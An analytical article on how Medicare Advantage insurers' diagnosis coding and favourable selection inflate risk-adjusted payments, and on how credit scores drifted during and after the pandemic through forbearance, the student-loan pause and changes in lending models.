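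Many ways of raising a score also lower the risk of default. Someone who pays off a credit card out of her wages gets a higher score and owes less, so a lender that approves her on the new score is making no mistake. If she clears the card with a loan from her brother, her score rises by the same amount, because the family loan is not in her credit file, but she owes as much as before. The two repayments look identical to a scoring model. (Scores can also rise across a whole population without anyone aiming at them, as happened during the pandemic.)

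Among mortgages insured by two federal agencies in 2008 and 2009, Bubb and Kaufman found far more loans at scores of exactly 620 and 660 than at the scores on either side, and they suggest that people may have delayed applying until they reached the cutoff. Waiting probably made a borrower a little safer if she spent those months paying bills on time, but not if she only picked the month when her card balance happened to be lowest.

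## How insurers' diagnosis coding raises Medicare risk scores

In Medicare Advantage, the private alternative to standard Medicare, insurers send the government the diagnoses that help set their own payments. Borrowers, by contrast, have limited control over their credit files, because lenders supply most of the data. The Medicare Payment Advisory Commission (MedPAC), a public body that advises Congress, reports in *The Medicare Advantage program* (2026) that Medicare Advantage plans covered 34.9 million people in 2025, 55% of those eligible, and that the government will pay the plans about $615 billion in 2026.

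### From a diagnosis to a payment

In traditional Medicare, the government pays doctors and hospitals for each service. A Medicare Advantage plan receives a fixed sum for each member, whatever care that member uses. The sum is the member's risk score multiplied by a base rate, which depends on the plan's bid and local spending. The average person in traditional Medicare has a score of 1. Adjusting payments for risk is meant to keep insurers from profiting by avoiding sick people.

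The Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), the agency that runs Medicare, fits the score to the claims of people in traditional Medicare. A linear regression relates one year's diagnoses, along with age, sex and a few other facts, to the next year's spending. The current version has 115 condition groups, as Enache and Rose (2026), in *Time-to-Event Estimation with Unreliably Reported Events in Medicare Health Plan Payment*, explain. The payment for a member is

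base rate × (sum of weights ÷ normalisation factor) × (1 − coding cut)

The normalisation factor keeps the average score in traditional Medicare at 1 in later years. Congress requires the coding cut because insurers record more diagnoses than doctors in traditional Medicare do. For 2027, CMS's *Announcement of Calendar Year (CY) 2027 Medicare Advantage (MA) Capitation Rates* (2026) sets the factor at 1.079 and the cut at 5.9%, the legal minimum. With a base rate of $12,000, recording a condition with a weight of 0.3 therefore adds

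$12,000 × 0.3 ÷ 1.079 × 0.941 ≈ $3,140

This is a fairly typical amount. MedPAC puts the average for the 20 most common condition groups at about $3,400 a year.

Insurers have a strong reason to list every diagnosis, while doctors in traditional Medicare have little, because their pay mostly depends on the procedure. Insurers find more diagnoses through health risk assessments, which are questionnaires that can add a condition nobody treated that year, and through chart reviews, in which they search medical records for diagnoses that the doctor did not report. According to *Chart Reviews Increase Payments to Medicare Advantage Insurers*, by the health policy research organisation KFF, 62% of members had at least one chart review record in 2022. The added diagnoses raised the payment for one member in six.

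Medicare wants these risk scores to predict cost, so the problem lies in their inputs rather than in using cost as a proxy for health need. *Exposure to the new Medicare Advantage risk adjustment model varies across insurers* identifies the core assumption that a Medicare Advantage member is as healthy and will cost as much as a person in traditional Medicare with the same recorded conditions.

### How accurate diagnoses can cause overpayment

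Coding intensity is the extent to which an insurer records more diagnoses, or more serious ones, than doctors in traditional Medicare would record for the same patients. It can raise payments even if every diagnosis is accurate.

Suppose 100 people are in traditional Medicare. The 80 without a certain disease cost $10,000 a year each, and the 20 with it cost $15,000 each. Doctors record the disease in only ten of the 20. The 90 people without a recorded diagnosis cost $10,556 on average, because ten of them have the disease too. A model fitted to these claims predicts $10,556 for a person without the diagnosis and $4,444 more for a person with it.

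An identical group then joins a private plan that correctly records all 20 cases. They would have cost traditional Medicare $1,100,000, but the formula pays the plan $1,144,444, or 4% too much. If the plan also recorded the disease in five people without it, the overpayment would rise to 6%. No one could tell from the totals alone how much of the overpayment came from thorough records and how much from false ones.

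MedPAC likewise counts both under coding intensity and says that the causes often can't be separated with the available data. It cites a county-level study by Geruso and Layton (2020), who found that risk scores rose about 6% faster than in traditional Medicare in the first year after people joined Medicare Advantage, and about 2% faster in the second. The jump when people join fits a change in how diagnoses are recorded better than a sudden change in health. It also fits Goodhart's law, since the diagnoses bring in money only after people switch.

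### Favourable selection

Even if Medicare Advantage plans recorded diagnoses the same way as traditional Medicare, they could be overpaid for people who cost less than their risk scores predict. Such people join Medicare Advantage more often than people who cost more than predicted, a pattern called favourable selection.

Favourable selection, in which a plan's members cost less than their scores predict, can be large because costs vary greatly among people with the same score. Health Affairs Forefront's *MedPAC Findings Versus the Insurance Industry* (2026), co-written by a former MedPAC vice chair, reports that average risk-adjusted spending is about three and a half times the median. About 70% of people cost less than the average. Selection can be favourable without insurers doing anything to cause it, since someone who rarely sees a doctor may not mind a plan's restricted choice of doctors,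 while someone in the middle of expensive treatment may stay away. It can also be favourable among very sick people, if those who join cost less than others with equally high scores. MedPAC cites Brown and colleagues (2014) and more than a dozen other studies as evidence of favourable selection.

The two gaps can occur together. Suppose a man's records in traditional Medicare predict a cost of $12,000, but he would actually cost $10,800. He joins a plan whose extra diagnoses raise his score by 10%, and the government then applies the 5.9% cut. The plan receives $12,000 × 1.10 × 0.941, or about $12,420. That is $1,620 more than his actual cost, with $1,200 (11% of his actual cost) coming from selection and $420 (4%) from coding.

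Those shares match MedPAC's estimates for the whole programme in 2026:

| Source of the difference | Share of what traditional Medicare would spend | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| Before selection and coding | −1% | −$3 billion |
| Favourable selection | +11% | +$57 billion |
| Coding, after the 5.9% cut | +4% | +$22 billion |
| Total | +14% | +$76 billion |

Much of the $76 billion pays for lower charges to members and for extras such as dental care, so the figure does not measure insurers' profits. Members value these extras, and most people in traditional Medicare must buy them separately. Insurers' supporters often object that MedPAC ignores these benefits. Their objection is a good reason to ask whether the benefits are worth the money, but it does not change the estimate of how much more the government spends.

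### How MedPAC estimates the two gaps

To estimate selection, MedPAC looks at people who moved from traditional Medicare into a private plan. It compares their spending in the year before the move, relative to their risk scores, with that of people in the same county who stayed. Private plans could not have influenced the spending or diagnoses before the move. The difference tends to shrink over time as unusually low costs rise towards the average, so MedPAC adjusts for this and for members who later leave or die.

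MedPAC then extends the result to members who had not spent long enough in traditional Medicare to be measured, matching them by year of joining, eligibility for Medicaid (the public programme for people on low incomes) and whether they died soon afterwards. For 2023, MedPAC concluded that members would have cost 91% of what their scores predicted, which means that paying the full predicted amount is about 10% too much.

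For coding, MedPAC compares the average scores of the two populations after allowing for differences in age, sex, Medicaid eligibility and residence in an institution. Enache and Rose give the formula for this demographic estimate of coding intensity, or DECI:

DECI = (private plans' average score ÷ traditional Medicare's average score) ÷ (the same ratio for scores based on demographics alone)

If private plans' members have an average risk score 12.2% higher than people in traditional Medicare, and demographics explain 2%, DECI is 1.122 ÷ 1.02 = 1.10. MedPAC attributes the whole remaining 10% to coding. The 5.9% cut to scores reduces that difference to about 4%.

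This method assumes that demographically similar people are equally sick in the two programmes. MedPAC (2026) listed this as a limitation when presenting the method at a research conference. The estimate is too high if private plans attract sicker people and too low if they attract healthier ones.

Laboratory results and medical records can partly test the assumption that people in Medicare Advantage and traditional Medicare are equally healthy. Oseran and colleagues, whose study MedPAC cites, used both and found that obesity, high blood pressure, high blood fats and chronic kidney disease were no more common in Medicare Advantage. Yet in other research that MedPAC cites, insurers reported obesity 96% more often than doctors in traditional Medicare did, and moderate (stage 3) kidney disease 56% more often. Worse health can't easily explain these extra diagnoses. Diabetes was more common in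 Medicare Advantage, however, so the assumption of equal health is not exactly right.

### Is the coding gap 2% or 4%?

In January 2026 four CMS officials, including Chris Klomp, the director of Medicare, published a much lower estimate of excess coding. According to *Contextualizing new estimates of coding intensity in Medicare advantage* (Adler, Feyman and Ippolito, 2026), the officials applied V28, the newest version of the risk model, to data from 2022, when an older version was still in force. They estimated that 1.5 to 2 percentage points of excess coding remained after the 5.9% cut.

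Better Medicare Alliance (2026), which campaigns for Medicare Advantage, compared this with MedPAC's earlier estimate of 10% and said the difference raised serious questions about MedPAC's method. But the two figures are for different models, as the table shows.

| Estimate | Year | Risk model | Excess after the 5.9% cut |
|---|---|---|---|
| MedPAC and CMS officials | 2022 | V24, then in force | 10% |
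| CMS officials | 2022 | V28, had it applied | 1.5–2% |
| MedPAC | 2026 | V28, in force | 4% |

The CMS officials' figure is 2% and MedPAC's is 4% mainly because they are for different years. The assumption of equal health does not explain the difference, since both used DECI and they agree about the old model. KFF's *Decoding Medicare Advantage Coding Intensity* (2026) notes that coding intensity has grown consistently, and MedPAC assumes growth of 0.7 percentage points a year. At that rate, 1.5 to 2 points would become 4.3 to 4.8 after four years, slightly more than MedPAC's estimate.

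The officials' figure also assumes that insurers would have recorded the same diagnoses under V28 as they did under the old model. Adler and colleagues think this probably overstates V28's effect, because insurers can shift their effort to diagnoses that still raise payments. MedPAC's 4% is also a projection, based on one year of scores under V28 and a growth rate measured under the old model. After CMS introduced an earlier model that also dropped some diagnoses, coding grew faster between 2014 and 2015 as insurers adapted, and 4% will be too low if that happens again.

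MedPAC's estimates have changed by more than the roughly two points in dispute. In March 2025 it projected that private plans' scores would be 16% too high in 2025, before the cut was applied. A year later it lowered that estimate to 12%. The first actual V28 scores and slower growth in coding since the pandemic each accounted for almost half of the revision.

AHIP, the insurers' trade association, argues in *CMS Effectively Rebuts MedPAC Estimates on Coding Intensity in Medicare* (2025) that CMS rejected MedPAC's figures by cutting 2026 scores by only 5.9%, the legal minimum, when it could have cut them by more. This is weak evidence, because CMS has never gone above the minimum and its own officials later found excess coding beyond what the 5.9% cut removes.

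Under-recording in traditional Medicare is a better objection. Enache and Rose warn that researchers who ignore it will overestimate the differences between the programmes. In their simulated data, missing diagnoses affected a measure similar to DECI more than the measures they propose. Under-recording matters a great deal when estimating how often insurers exaggerate illness, since part of the 4% may consist of real conditions that doctors in traditional Medicare didn't record. It matters much less when estimating how much more the government pays, since the plan in the example of 100 people received 4% too much even though its list of diagnoses was completely accurate.

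### The larger dispute, over selection

One percentage point is worth about $5.4 billion in 2026, so the gap between the two coding figures is $11 billion to $14 billion. More money depends on the estimate of selection, which requires MedPAC to make inferences about members it never observed in traditional Medicare.

Bozzi, Caplan and colleagues (2026), who all work for the Medicare Advantage insurer Humana, tested that step in *Advancing the measurement of favorable selection in Medicare Advantage*. They point out that only about a third of members are "switchers" whom researchers can follow from traditional Medicare. For everyone else, they used the plans' own records of care, priced each service at traditional Medicare's rates and divided the total by the risk score.

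Suppose switchers would have cost 90% of what their scores predict. In the private plans' records, switchers cost $900 a month for each unit of risk, and other members cost $960. If $900 corresponds to 90%, then $960 corresponds to 96%. With switchers making up a third of members, the average is 94%, which implies that the government pays 6.4% too much. Applying the switchers' 90% to all members would raise the estimated overpayment to 11%.

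With this approach, Bozzi and colleagues estimated that selection raised payments by 4.9% to 5.8% in 2020–2022, compared with 8.2% to 8.8% when they tried to reproduce MedPAC's method. In its 2025 report, MedPAC had estimated 10% for 2022.

The Humana approach replaces one assumption with others. It measures people after they join, when a plan may have limited their care or added to their diagnoses. If plans record more diagnoses for switchers than for other members, switchers' cost per unit of risk will look too low, the others will look expensive by comparison, and the estimate of selection will be too small. Records of care may also be incomplete. Bozzi and colleagues adjusted for the type of plan and tested different levels of coding, but they acknowledge that such influences are hard to remove fully.

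Two recent studies, one by the data company Inovalon, support MedPAC's approach. They found even stronger favourable selection among people who joined private plans as soon as they became eligible than MedPAC found among switchers. Another Inovalon study, supported by AHIP, found the opposite, that private plans attract people who cost more than predicted, but its sample is a poor guide to the plans' 35 million members. According to Health Affairs Forefront, the study followed only 10,287 people who had been insured for three years before turning 65, joined a plan within three months of that birthday and then stayed for two years.

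There is good evidence that selection raises payments, and even Humana's researchers find that it does. It is less certain whether selection adds 5% or 10%. The size of the increase depends mostly on the two-thirds of members who were not switchers.

### What V28 changed

CMS phased in V28 by thirds from 2024 to 2026. V28 removed about 2,000 diagnosis codes that Adler and colleagues describe as particularly open to strategic recording. It also stopped giving extra weight to more severe forms of some conditions. Private plans had recorded diabetes without complications less often than doctors in traditional Medicare, but diabetes with complications far more often. V28 therefore gives all three of its diabetes groups the same weight, so a plan still gains by recording diabetes but gains nothing extra by recording a more severe form.

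MedPAC could measure the new model's effect because it had scores for the same people under both models. In 2024, private plans' scores would have been about 18% too high under the old model alone and about 9% too high under V28 alone. Each third of the phase-in therefore lowered the excess by about 2.9 percentage points. The actual excess fell from 17% in 2023 to 14% in 2024, and MedPAC projects 10% for 2026, before the 5.9% cut. The comparison of the two models is the strongest evidence that changing the inputs can narrow the gap, although it covers only one year, when insurers were still early in adjusting to the new model.

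A uniform cut leaves large differences between insurers. Eight organisations still had scores more than 20% too high in 2024, while 16% of members were in plans whose extra coding was smaller than the cut. A plan that inflates its scores by 25% still has scores almost 18% too high after the cut, while one that inflates them by 2% ends up with scores 4% too low. *Insurer-Level Estimates of Revenue From Differential Coding in Medicare Advantage* (2025), a study of 193 insurers, found that UnitedHealth Group received 42% of the $33 billion that insurers gained from coding differences in 2021, according to AJMC (2025).

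### The 2027 rule on chart reviews

From 2027, CMS will ignore diagnoses from "unlinked" chart reviews, those that an insurer cannot tie to a particular visit or other episode of care, except for people who have moved from one Medicare Advantage organisation to another. The exception may exist because a new insurer has no visit records of its own from the previous year to link the diagnoses to.

CMS's *2027 Medicare Advantage and Part D Rate Announcement* (2026) estimates that the rule will lower payments by 1.53% on average. Without the exception, the reduction would have been 1.78%. Patil and Graham's *CMS Takes Aim at Upcoding* valued the original proposal at over $7 billion. That proposal had no exception, but it came with a different risk model.

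The rule does not affect most chart reviews. In 2022, unlinked reviews supplied only a third of the diagnoses that insurers added through chart reviews, according to KFF. Insurers may also try harder to link diagnoses to visits, which would preserve the payments. The rule does not cover health risk assessments either. Arnold Ventures (2026), a philanthropy that wrote to CMS about the proposal, cites a MedPAC finding that assessments and chart reviews together account for about half of coding intensity.

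CMS expects the underlying trend to raise private plans' scores by an average of 2.5% in 2027, more than the rule takes away. That figure reflects changes in who the members are as well as excess coding. CMS had proposed refitting the model to 2023 diagnoses and 2024 spending, but it kept the existing weights, based on data from 2018 and 2019, to give the market more time to adjust to V28. Fiedler (2026) had told the agency in *Comments on the 2027 Medicare Part C and D Advance Notice* that the coding gap tends to grow when policy stays the same.

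Since 2016, MedPAC has recommended that Congress go further by excluding all diagnoses taken from health risk assessments, using two years of records so that a condition missed in one year still counts, and then cutting scores by enough to remove the remaining difference. For 2026, a uniform cut would have to be 9.3%, which would penalise plans with little extra coding even more. MedPAC therefore says a fairer policy would reduce scores most where coding is most intensive.

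Medicare could also fit the model to private plans' own data. Carlin, Feldman and Jung took a first step in *Risk Adjustment in the Medicare Advantage Population Using Encounter Data* (2026), re-estimating V28 on records from 2016 to 2022 and valuing care at standard fees. In the example of 100 people, a model fitted to the plan's complete records would produce the true figures, $10,000 plus $5,000 for the disease, and the 4% overpayment would disappear. But the weights would reflect average coding across all private plans, so an insurer could still gain by recording more diagnoses than its competitors.

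## When conditions change: credit scores during and after the pandemic

Drift is a change over time in the relation between a score and an outcome that happens without anyone trying to exploit the score. It can weaken that relation. When drift occurs, the default rate E[Y′ | s, t] depends on the date t as well as on the score s. Before 2008, the default rate at a given score changed partly because lenders' incentives changed. In 2020, the causes were a pandemic, a large government rescue and a law about what lenders could report in credit files.

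### A shift in level and a loss of ranking

Drift can change the risk at every score or weaken the score's ranking of borrowers. In this invented example, a lender has 1,000 borrowers in each of three score bands.

| Score band | Default rate at first | After a shift in level | After a loss of ranking |
|---|---|---|---|
| 600–659 | 10% | 15.5% | 6% |
| 660–719 | 5% | 8% | 5% |
| 720–779 | 2% | 3.3% | 6% |
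| All borrowers | 5.7% | 8.9% | 5.7% |
| AUC | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.50 |

If the lender breaks even at a default rate of 6%, it starts to lose money on the middle band when that band's rate rises from 5% to 8%. The bands are still in the same order, so the lender can stop these losses by raising the cutoff to 720. If the ranking is lost, no cutoff helps, because borrowers with high scores default as often as those with low ones. The lender could not detect a lost ranking from the overall default rate, or a change in the level of defaults from the AUC.

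### Why scores rose in a recession

US unemployment reached 14.8% in April 2020, yet credit scores rose. In *Credit Scores Since the COVID-19 Outbreak*, a study from the Federal Reserve Bank of Boston, Kowalik, Liu and Wang (2021) found that the average household score rose seven points between March and September, from a steady level of about 712. After the investment bank Lehman Brothers failed in 2008, scores took three years to make a similar gain. The lowest scores rose the most in 2020, with a gain of 16 points at the 5th percentile and almost none at the 95th.

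Part of the explanation is the CARES Act, the relief law of March 2020. It let homeowners with federally backed mortgages enter forbearance, a pause in payments without penalty, and it automatically paused payments on student loans held by the Department of Education. Goodman, Li and colleagues (2021) explain in *Developments in the Credit Score Distribution over 2020* that lenders may ordinarily report a loan in forbearance as past due, but the act required them to report it as current. Meanwhile, lockdowns gave people less to spend money on, and stimulus payments and higher unemployment benefits helped them pay down their credit cards. Lower card balances raise a score because scoring models include utilisation, the share of a card's limit in use.

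The New York Fed's *What's Next for Forborne Borrowers?* (2021) reports that credit scores rose by an average of 14 points in a year among mortgage borrowers who took forbearance, and by seven points among those who did not. Yet in March 2021 more than 70% of the borrowers still in forbearance were making no payments. Their credit files looked as if they were paying every month, which raises a score most when the file contains earlier missed payments. Mortgage borrowers who started with scores below 620 gained an average of 57 points.

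These gains do not measure the effect of forbearance, because the people who took it started with lower scores, and low scores tend to rise over time as old missed payments matter less. Still, some of the improvement clearly came from the reporting rule alone. According to Insurance Journal's *Fed Warns Credit Scores ‘May Lose Some Power’ After Covid* (2021), about 8% of borrowers were already behind on their mortgages when they entered forbearance, and lenders then reported the vast majority of them as current.

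Such changes can produce the shift from 5% to 8% in the middle band of the example. Suppose 300 of the band's 1,000 borrowers moved into it because paused loans raised their scores, and each has a 15% risk of default. The other 700 still default at 5%. The band then has 45 + 35 = 80 defaults, or 8%, although no borrower in it has become riskier.

The reporting rule is a borderline case of drift, since Congress intended it to protect people's credit records. But borrowers took forbearance because they needed the money, not to raise their scores, and student-loan borrowers got it without asking.

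### Was the main cause forbearance or lower card balances?

Two groups of Federal Reserve economists, using the same credit files, disagree about the main cause of the rise in credit scores during the pandemic. Goodman and colleagues conclude that the rise was largely due to forbearance. Kowalik and colleagues conclude that the main cause was falling card utilisation, and that forbearance contributed little to the rise in the average score.

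Kowalik and colleagues ran regressions relating each household's change in score to changes in its debts. Changes in card debt explained 20% to 25% of the variation in score changes from March to June 2020, compared with 2% to 5% each for mortgages, car loans and consumer finance loans. A fall of ten percentage points in utilisation was associated with a rise of about nine points in the score. Using such estimates, they calculated that lower utilisation accounted for about 30% of the score increase in the lowest tenth of households and 40% to 45% in the rest.

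They then estimated how much forbearance protected credit scores. In 2019, missing a quarter's mortgage payments lowered a household's score by about 11 to 14 points. In 2020, households that skipped payments under forbearance lost only about one point. This protection had little effect on the average score because fewer than 2% of households were in mortgage forbearance and not paying. Without the protection, the average gain from March to June would have been 4.4 − 0.02 × 13 = 4.14 points, instead of 4.4.

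Kowalik and colleagues left student loans out of this calculation because the government had suspended payments on them, although this was the largest automatic pause. They also measured the effect of forbearance only on households that had been up to date. Forbearance keeps an up-to-date borrower's score from falling, whereas marking a late borrower as current raises her score. The New York Fed's *Credit Score Impacts from Past Due Student Loan Payments* (2025) shows that the median score among people who had been late on a student loan in 2019 but had not defaulted rose from 501 to 575 within a year.

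Goodman and colleagues did include student loans. They point out that delinquency among people with scores in the lowest quarter fell most for mortgages and student loans, the two kinds of debt for which the law required forbearance. But they did not calculate how much of the increase was due to forbearance, and they also found that card utilisation fell in this group.

The two causes also overlap. The New York Fed's *What Happens during Mortgage Forbearance?* (2021) found that people in forbearance tended to pay down more of their other debts. If a family skips a $1,500 mortgage payment and puts the money towards its credit card, a regression counts the smaller card balance as lower utilisation, even though forbearance made the card payment possible.

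The Boston study is therefore good evidence that card balances mattered more than mortgage forbearance for the average household, but weak evidence about people with the lowest scores, whose scores rose most and for whom the student-loan figures support the Board's explanation. The difference matters to lenders because a family that has paid off a card owes less, at least for a while, whereas a family whose missed payments no longer appear in its file is no safer to lend to than before.

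Lenders seem to have been wary of the higher scores. Goodman and colleagues found that among people in the lowest quarter, the share of credit applicants who opened an account fell sharply early in the pandemic and stayed low. Lenders' caution limited the damage inflated scores could cause, but it probably also denied credit to some people whose finances really had improved.

### Did the higher scores last?

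If pandemic credit scores overstated how likely people were to repay, those whose scores had recently risen should later have fallen behind on payments unusually often. Sánchez and Mori of the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis tested this in their 2023 paper *The Role of Credit Scores in the Recent Rise in Credit Card Delinquency*. For each quarter since 2003, they identified people aged 20 to 64 whose score had been below 600 three years earlier and above 600 one year earlier. For 2022, these were people who crossed 600 between 2019 and 2021. They compared the share of this group who were at least 60 days late on a credit card with the share among everyone, excluding debts more than 120 days late.

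Before the pandemic, the two delinquency rates had followed similar patterns. Afterwards, the gap between them widened and stayed significantly wider than before. The group also grew, then returned to its earlier size by mid-2023. After the 2007–2009 recession, by contrast, the number of people crossing a score of 600 rose more slowly and did not fall sharply.

Sánchez and Mori call this "suggestive evidence" that people who improved their scores in the pandemic were financially different from those who had done so before. That caution suits the design, because people who recently had scores below 600 are more financially fragile than the average cardholder, and the high prices and rising interest rates of 2022 might have hurt them more even if their scores had been accurate. A stronger test would compare people who score 640 today but were at 560 before the pandemic with people who have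 been near 640 for years. If the first group defaulted more often, and by a wider margin than in earlier years, the relationship between score and default risk would have changed.

### The end of the student-loan pause

Student loans stayed paused much longer than mortgages. Borrowers did not have to pay until October 2023, and for a year after that the credit bureaus got no reports of missed payments. In late 2022 a programme called Fresh Start also marked defaulted loans as current. The median score of people who had been in default in 2019 rose from 564 to 608 in the year to early 2023.

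The New York Fed estimates that 15.6% of student-loan balances were more than 30 days late by September 2024. Those balances totaled more than $250 billion, owed by 9.7 million people. Credit files showed a delinquency rate below 1%, so for a year lenders could not tell from the files which applicants had stopped paying their student loans.

Missed payments reappeared in credit files in early 2025, and the recorded share of balances at least 90 days late rose to nearly 8% in one quarter. The New York Fed's *Student Loan Delinquencies Are Back, and Credit Scores Take a Tumble* (2025) gives the effect on the borrowers concerned:

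| Score at the end of 2024 | Borrowers newly recorded as 90 days late | Average change in score |
|---|---|---|
| Below 620 | 3.2 million | −74 |
| 620–719 | 2.0 million | −140 |
| 720 or above | 0.4 million | −177 |

More than 2.2 million people saw their credit scores fall by over 100 points. Most of that fall was a delayed correction. Someone who had paid nothing since 2023 was not much riskier in March 2025 than in December 2024, but a lender who saw her score in December would have greatly underestimated her risk. The 2.4 million people who had scored above 620 matter most, because many of them could have taken out mortgages, car loans or credit cards during the year when nobody reported their missed payments.

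The correction may also have gone too far for some borrowers. FICO (2026) notes that many had not made a student-loan payment since 2020, or ever, were unfamiliar with how to pay, and had problems with the companies collecting their payments. A payment missed out of confusion is a weaker sign of money trouble than one missed before the pandemic, but a scoring model built on older data gives both the same weight.

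Confusion is a less convincing explanation for people who missed payments for nine months, after which a federal student loan goes into default. According to the New York Fed's *Federal Student Loan Defaults Return After Pandemic Pause* (2026), about 1 million borrowers defaulted in the last quarter of 2025 and another 2.6 million in the first quarter of 2026. Among defaulters with a credit card, 56% were also behind on it, as were nearly 40% of those with a car loan and 20% of those with a mortgage. Defaulters' average credit score was only 567 before the missed payments were recorded, and it fell to 476 by the end of 2025.

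In 2019 only about one in four of these people was behind on a student loan or in default, so most could not have been identified from the student loans in their credit files at the time. Nearly 30% were paying on time, and nearly half had no loan yet or no payment due. The average defaulter was 38.9 years old, compared with 36.4 before the pandemic. The New York Fed found that the share aged 50 and over had grown by more than aging during the four-year pause would explain.

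The New York Fed thinks the largest wave of student-loan defaults has passed, though about 7 million people in SAVE, a repayment plan that courts blocked, have yet to resume payments. Farrington (2026), in *New York Fed*, reports that 10.9% of student-loan balances were at least 90 days late in the third quarter of 2026, although the rate at which balances became seriously late had fallen from 14.26% to 7.72% in a year. Derby (2026), in *NY Fed finds troubled debt levels ticked up in third quarter*, reports that only 5% of all household debt was in some form of trouble, which is consistent with conditions before the pandemic.

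### FICO scores in 2026

The average FICO score was 714 in April 2026, one point lower than a year earlier, and the median was 744. The average had peaked in April 2023. The one-point drop hides larger changes in both directions among people with student loans. About 3.2 million borrowers with a recent delinquency lost an average of 38 points over the year, while 4.9 million who had been late earlier but had since caught up or moved to another status gained 16. Another 12 million who had paid without a delinquency gained six.

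A stable average does not rule out drift, which shows up in how often people with a given score later fall behind. FICO follows accounts for a year after scoring and counts those that become at least 90 days late. Comparing the year to April 2026 with the year before, it found:

- Mortgages: delinquency rose by 0.1 percentage points in each of the two score bands below 620 and did not change in the higher bands.
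- Car loans: delinquency rose among people scoring below 580 and was flat in every other band.
- Credit cards: delinquency fell in every band, and most among people scoring below 600.
- Personal loans: delinquency fell notably among people scoring below 600.

FICO used different versions of its score for different products, so the results are not strictly comparable, but they suggest that recent drift has been mild and has mostly affected the level of risk at low scores. Lenders' choices may explain some of the drift. FICO thinks the improvement on cards is partly due to lenders tightening approval, which would mean that low scorers who hold cards are now a more carefully chosen group.

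Pandemic data can also mislead anyone who studies which debts people pay first. FICO ranks five kinds of debt by comparing how often people who hold two of them fall behind on each. Student loans ranked second in 2020–2022, above car loans and credit cards, because borrowers could hardly fall behind on a paused loan. In 2024–2026 they ranked last. Among people with both a credit card and a student loan, 21.3% fell seriously behind on the student loan and 14.0% on the card.

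### Machine-learned lending models

Lenders that use machine learning also had to predict defaults from pandemic-era records. Upstart, an online company whose models help lenders approve and price loans, described 2022 as a "perfect storm". In the Upstart (2023) earnings call, its chief executive, Dave Girouard, said that the withdrawal of federal stimulus, which he compared to a simulated recession, had disproportionately harmed the company's borrowers. But he also said, according to a transcript of the same speech (Upstart's *UPST Q4 2022 Earnings Call*), that lenders' Upstart portfolios had "met or exceeded expectations" since 2018.

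Both statements could be true, because errors in different years can cancel out. Suppose a model predicts a default rate of 8% every year, and the actual rate is 5% in 2020 and 11% in 2022. If the lender made the same number of loans in each year, the average default rate is 8%, as predicted, even though the model was off by three percentage points both times. Investors who bought only the 2022 loans would have had more defaults than the model predicted.

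In a later shareholder letter, Upstart came closer to admitting an error. It ran its newer tools for adjusting to the economy on data from 2022 onwards and concluded that they could have prevented part of the harm. This implies that the earlier models had not adjusted well enough. It suggests that their estimates of the level of risk were wrong, but does not show that they ranked borrowers badly.

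In its letter for 2025, Upstart reports that eight consecutive quarters of loans returned an average of 7.09 percentage points more than US government bonds. But those loans date from late 2023 onwards, after the difficult period, and high returns can also come from charging high interest. Judging the predictions requires a comparison of predicted and actual defaults, which none of these statements provides.

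### Correcting pandemic data

Lenders that build new scores have to decide what to do with loans from 2020 and 2021. Breeden (2025), in *Normalizing Pandemic Data for Credit Scoring*, reports that most lenders either leave those years out or include them without adjustment. Leaving them out discards information, but including them can make a model underestimate the risk of weak borrowers, because relief programmes kept many of those borrowers from defaulting. During the pandemic, many lenders went back to simple rules based on credit-bureau scores, but paused loans had distorted those scores too.

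Breeden instead estimates how much each month raised or lowered everyone's risk, and removes that before fitting the score. He begins with an age-period-cohort model, a method from the study of disease and population:

log-odds of default = F(age of loan) + G(date the loan was made) + H(calendar month)

F captures the way risk changes as a loan gets older, G the quality of loans made at a particular time, and H the conditions that all borrowers face in a given month. Once he has F and H, he fits the score with both held fixed:

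log-odds of default = F(age of loan) + H(calendar month) + c₁s₁ + c₂s₂ + … + cₖsₖ

The s's are facts recorded when the borrower applied, such as the credit score and the size of the loan relative to the home's value, and the c's are their weights. The data contain one row per loan per month, so the model can use the timing of defaults.

To see why this could help, suppose weak borrowers normally have a 4% chance of default and strong ones 1%, and pandemic relief halves everyone's odds. If a lender's records on weak borrowers come mostly from 2020 and its records on strong ones mostly from 2018, then without an adjustment the weak borrowers appear to have a risk of about 2%, only about twice that of the strong ones. If H, estimated from a much larger set of loans, captures the halving of odds in 2020, the model can account for it and recover the true ratio of about four to one.

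Breeden tried the method on 30-year fixed-rate mortgages from Fannie Mae, counting a loan as in default when it first became 60 days late. He fitted models to two-year periods between 2016 and 2024 and tested each on the other periods. The adjustment made no significant difference in most periods, but for 2020–2021 it raised the Gini statistic by an average of 0.28, equivalent to 0.14 on the AUC. The pattern was much the same for logistic regression and a machine-learning method based on decision trees, so the problem didn't depend on which was used.

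Breeden says that gain arises in training, when the model learns from pandemic loans without attributing the effects of relief to good credit. But he also reports a similar gain for models trained on other periods, which training on pandemic loans cannot explain. He argues that H cannot affect the ranking in a test because it moves everyone's risk equally in any given month. That is true within one month, but if the test pools all the months in a two-year period, H will raise the Gini by separating months with many defaults from months with few. That separation would not help a lender choose between two applicants.

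The tests also used the actual value of H for each month, which a lender setting interest rates in early 2020 would have had to forecast. Data alone also cannot fully separate the three parts of the first equation, because a loan's age is always the current date minus the date it was made. Breeden deals with this by assuming that H has no long-run trend, which is more reasonable for a history covering several recessions than for a new lender's few years of records. He works for an analytics company, and an independent test on cards or personal loans would be valuable.

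Breeden also finds that loans made from 2022 to 2024 were riskier in ways that standard inputs do not capture, as were loans made from 2006 to 2008. He attributes this to sudden changes in interest rates, which alter who applies for a loan. When rates jump, for instance, people who can wait may put off buying a home, so a higher share of applicants are people who cannot. The score he tested does not correct for this kind of drift, so he advises lenders to keep checking each new group of loans against the score's predictions.

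### Bail reform and old predictions

Changes in the courts can make pretrial risk tools less accurate. In *Danger Ahead* (2018), a law review article, John Logan Koepke and David Robinson argue that tools trained on defendants from before a bail reform will tend to overstate risk after it. They call these overestimates "zombie predictions". If a court starts sending text-message reminders or helping people with transport, fewer defendants should miss hearings, but the tool's predictions will still be based on data from the period when the court offered neither.

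The argument is persuasive for defendants whom judges would have released anyway. But a reform that also releases people whom judges used to jail can push the rate of missed hearings up. Suppose 1,000 defendants have the same score. Before the reform, judges released 800 of them, and 15% missed a hearing. Afterwards, reminders cut that rate to 10%, or 80 missed hearings. The court also releases the other 200, of whom 35% miss a hearing, adding 70. The total is 150 out of 1,000, so the old prediction of 15% is still correct for the whole group, although it is five points too high for the original 800.

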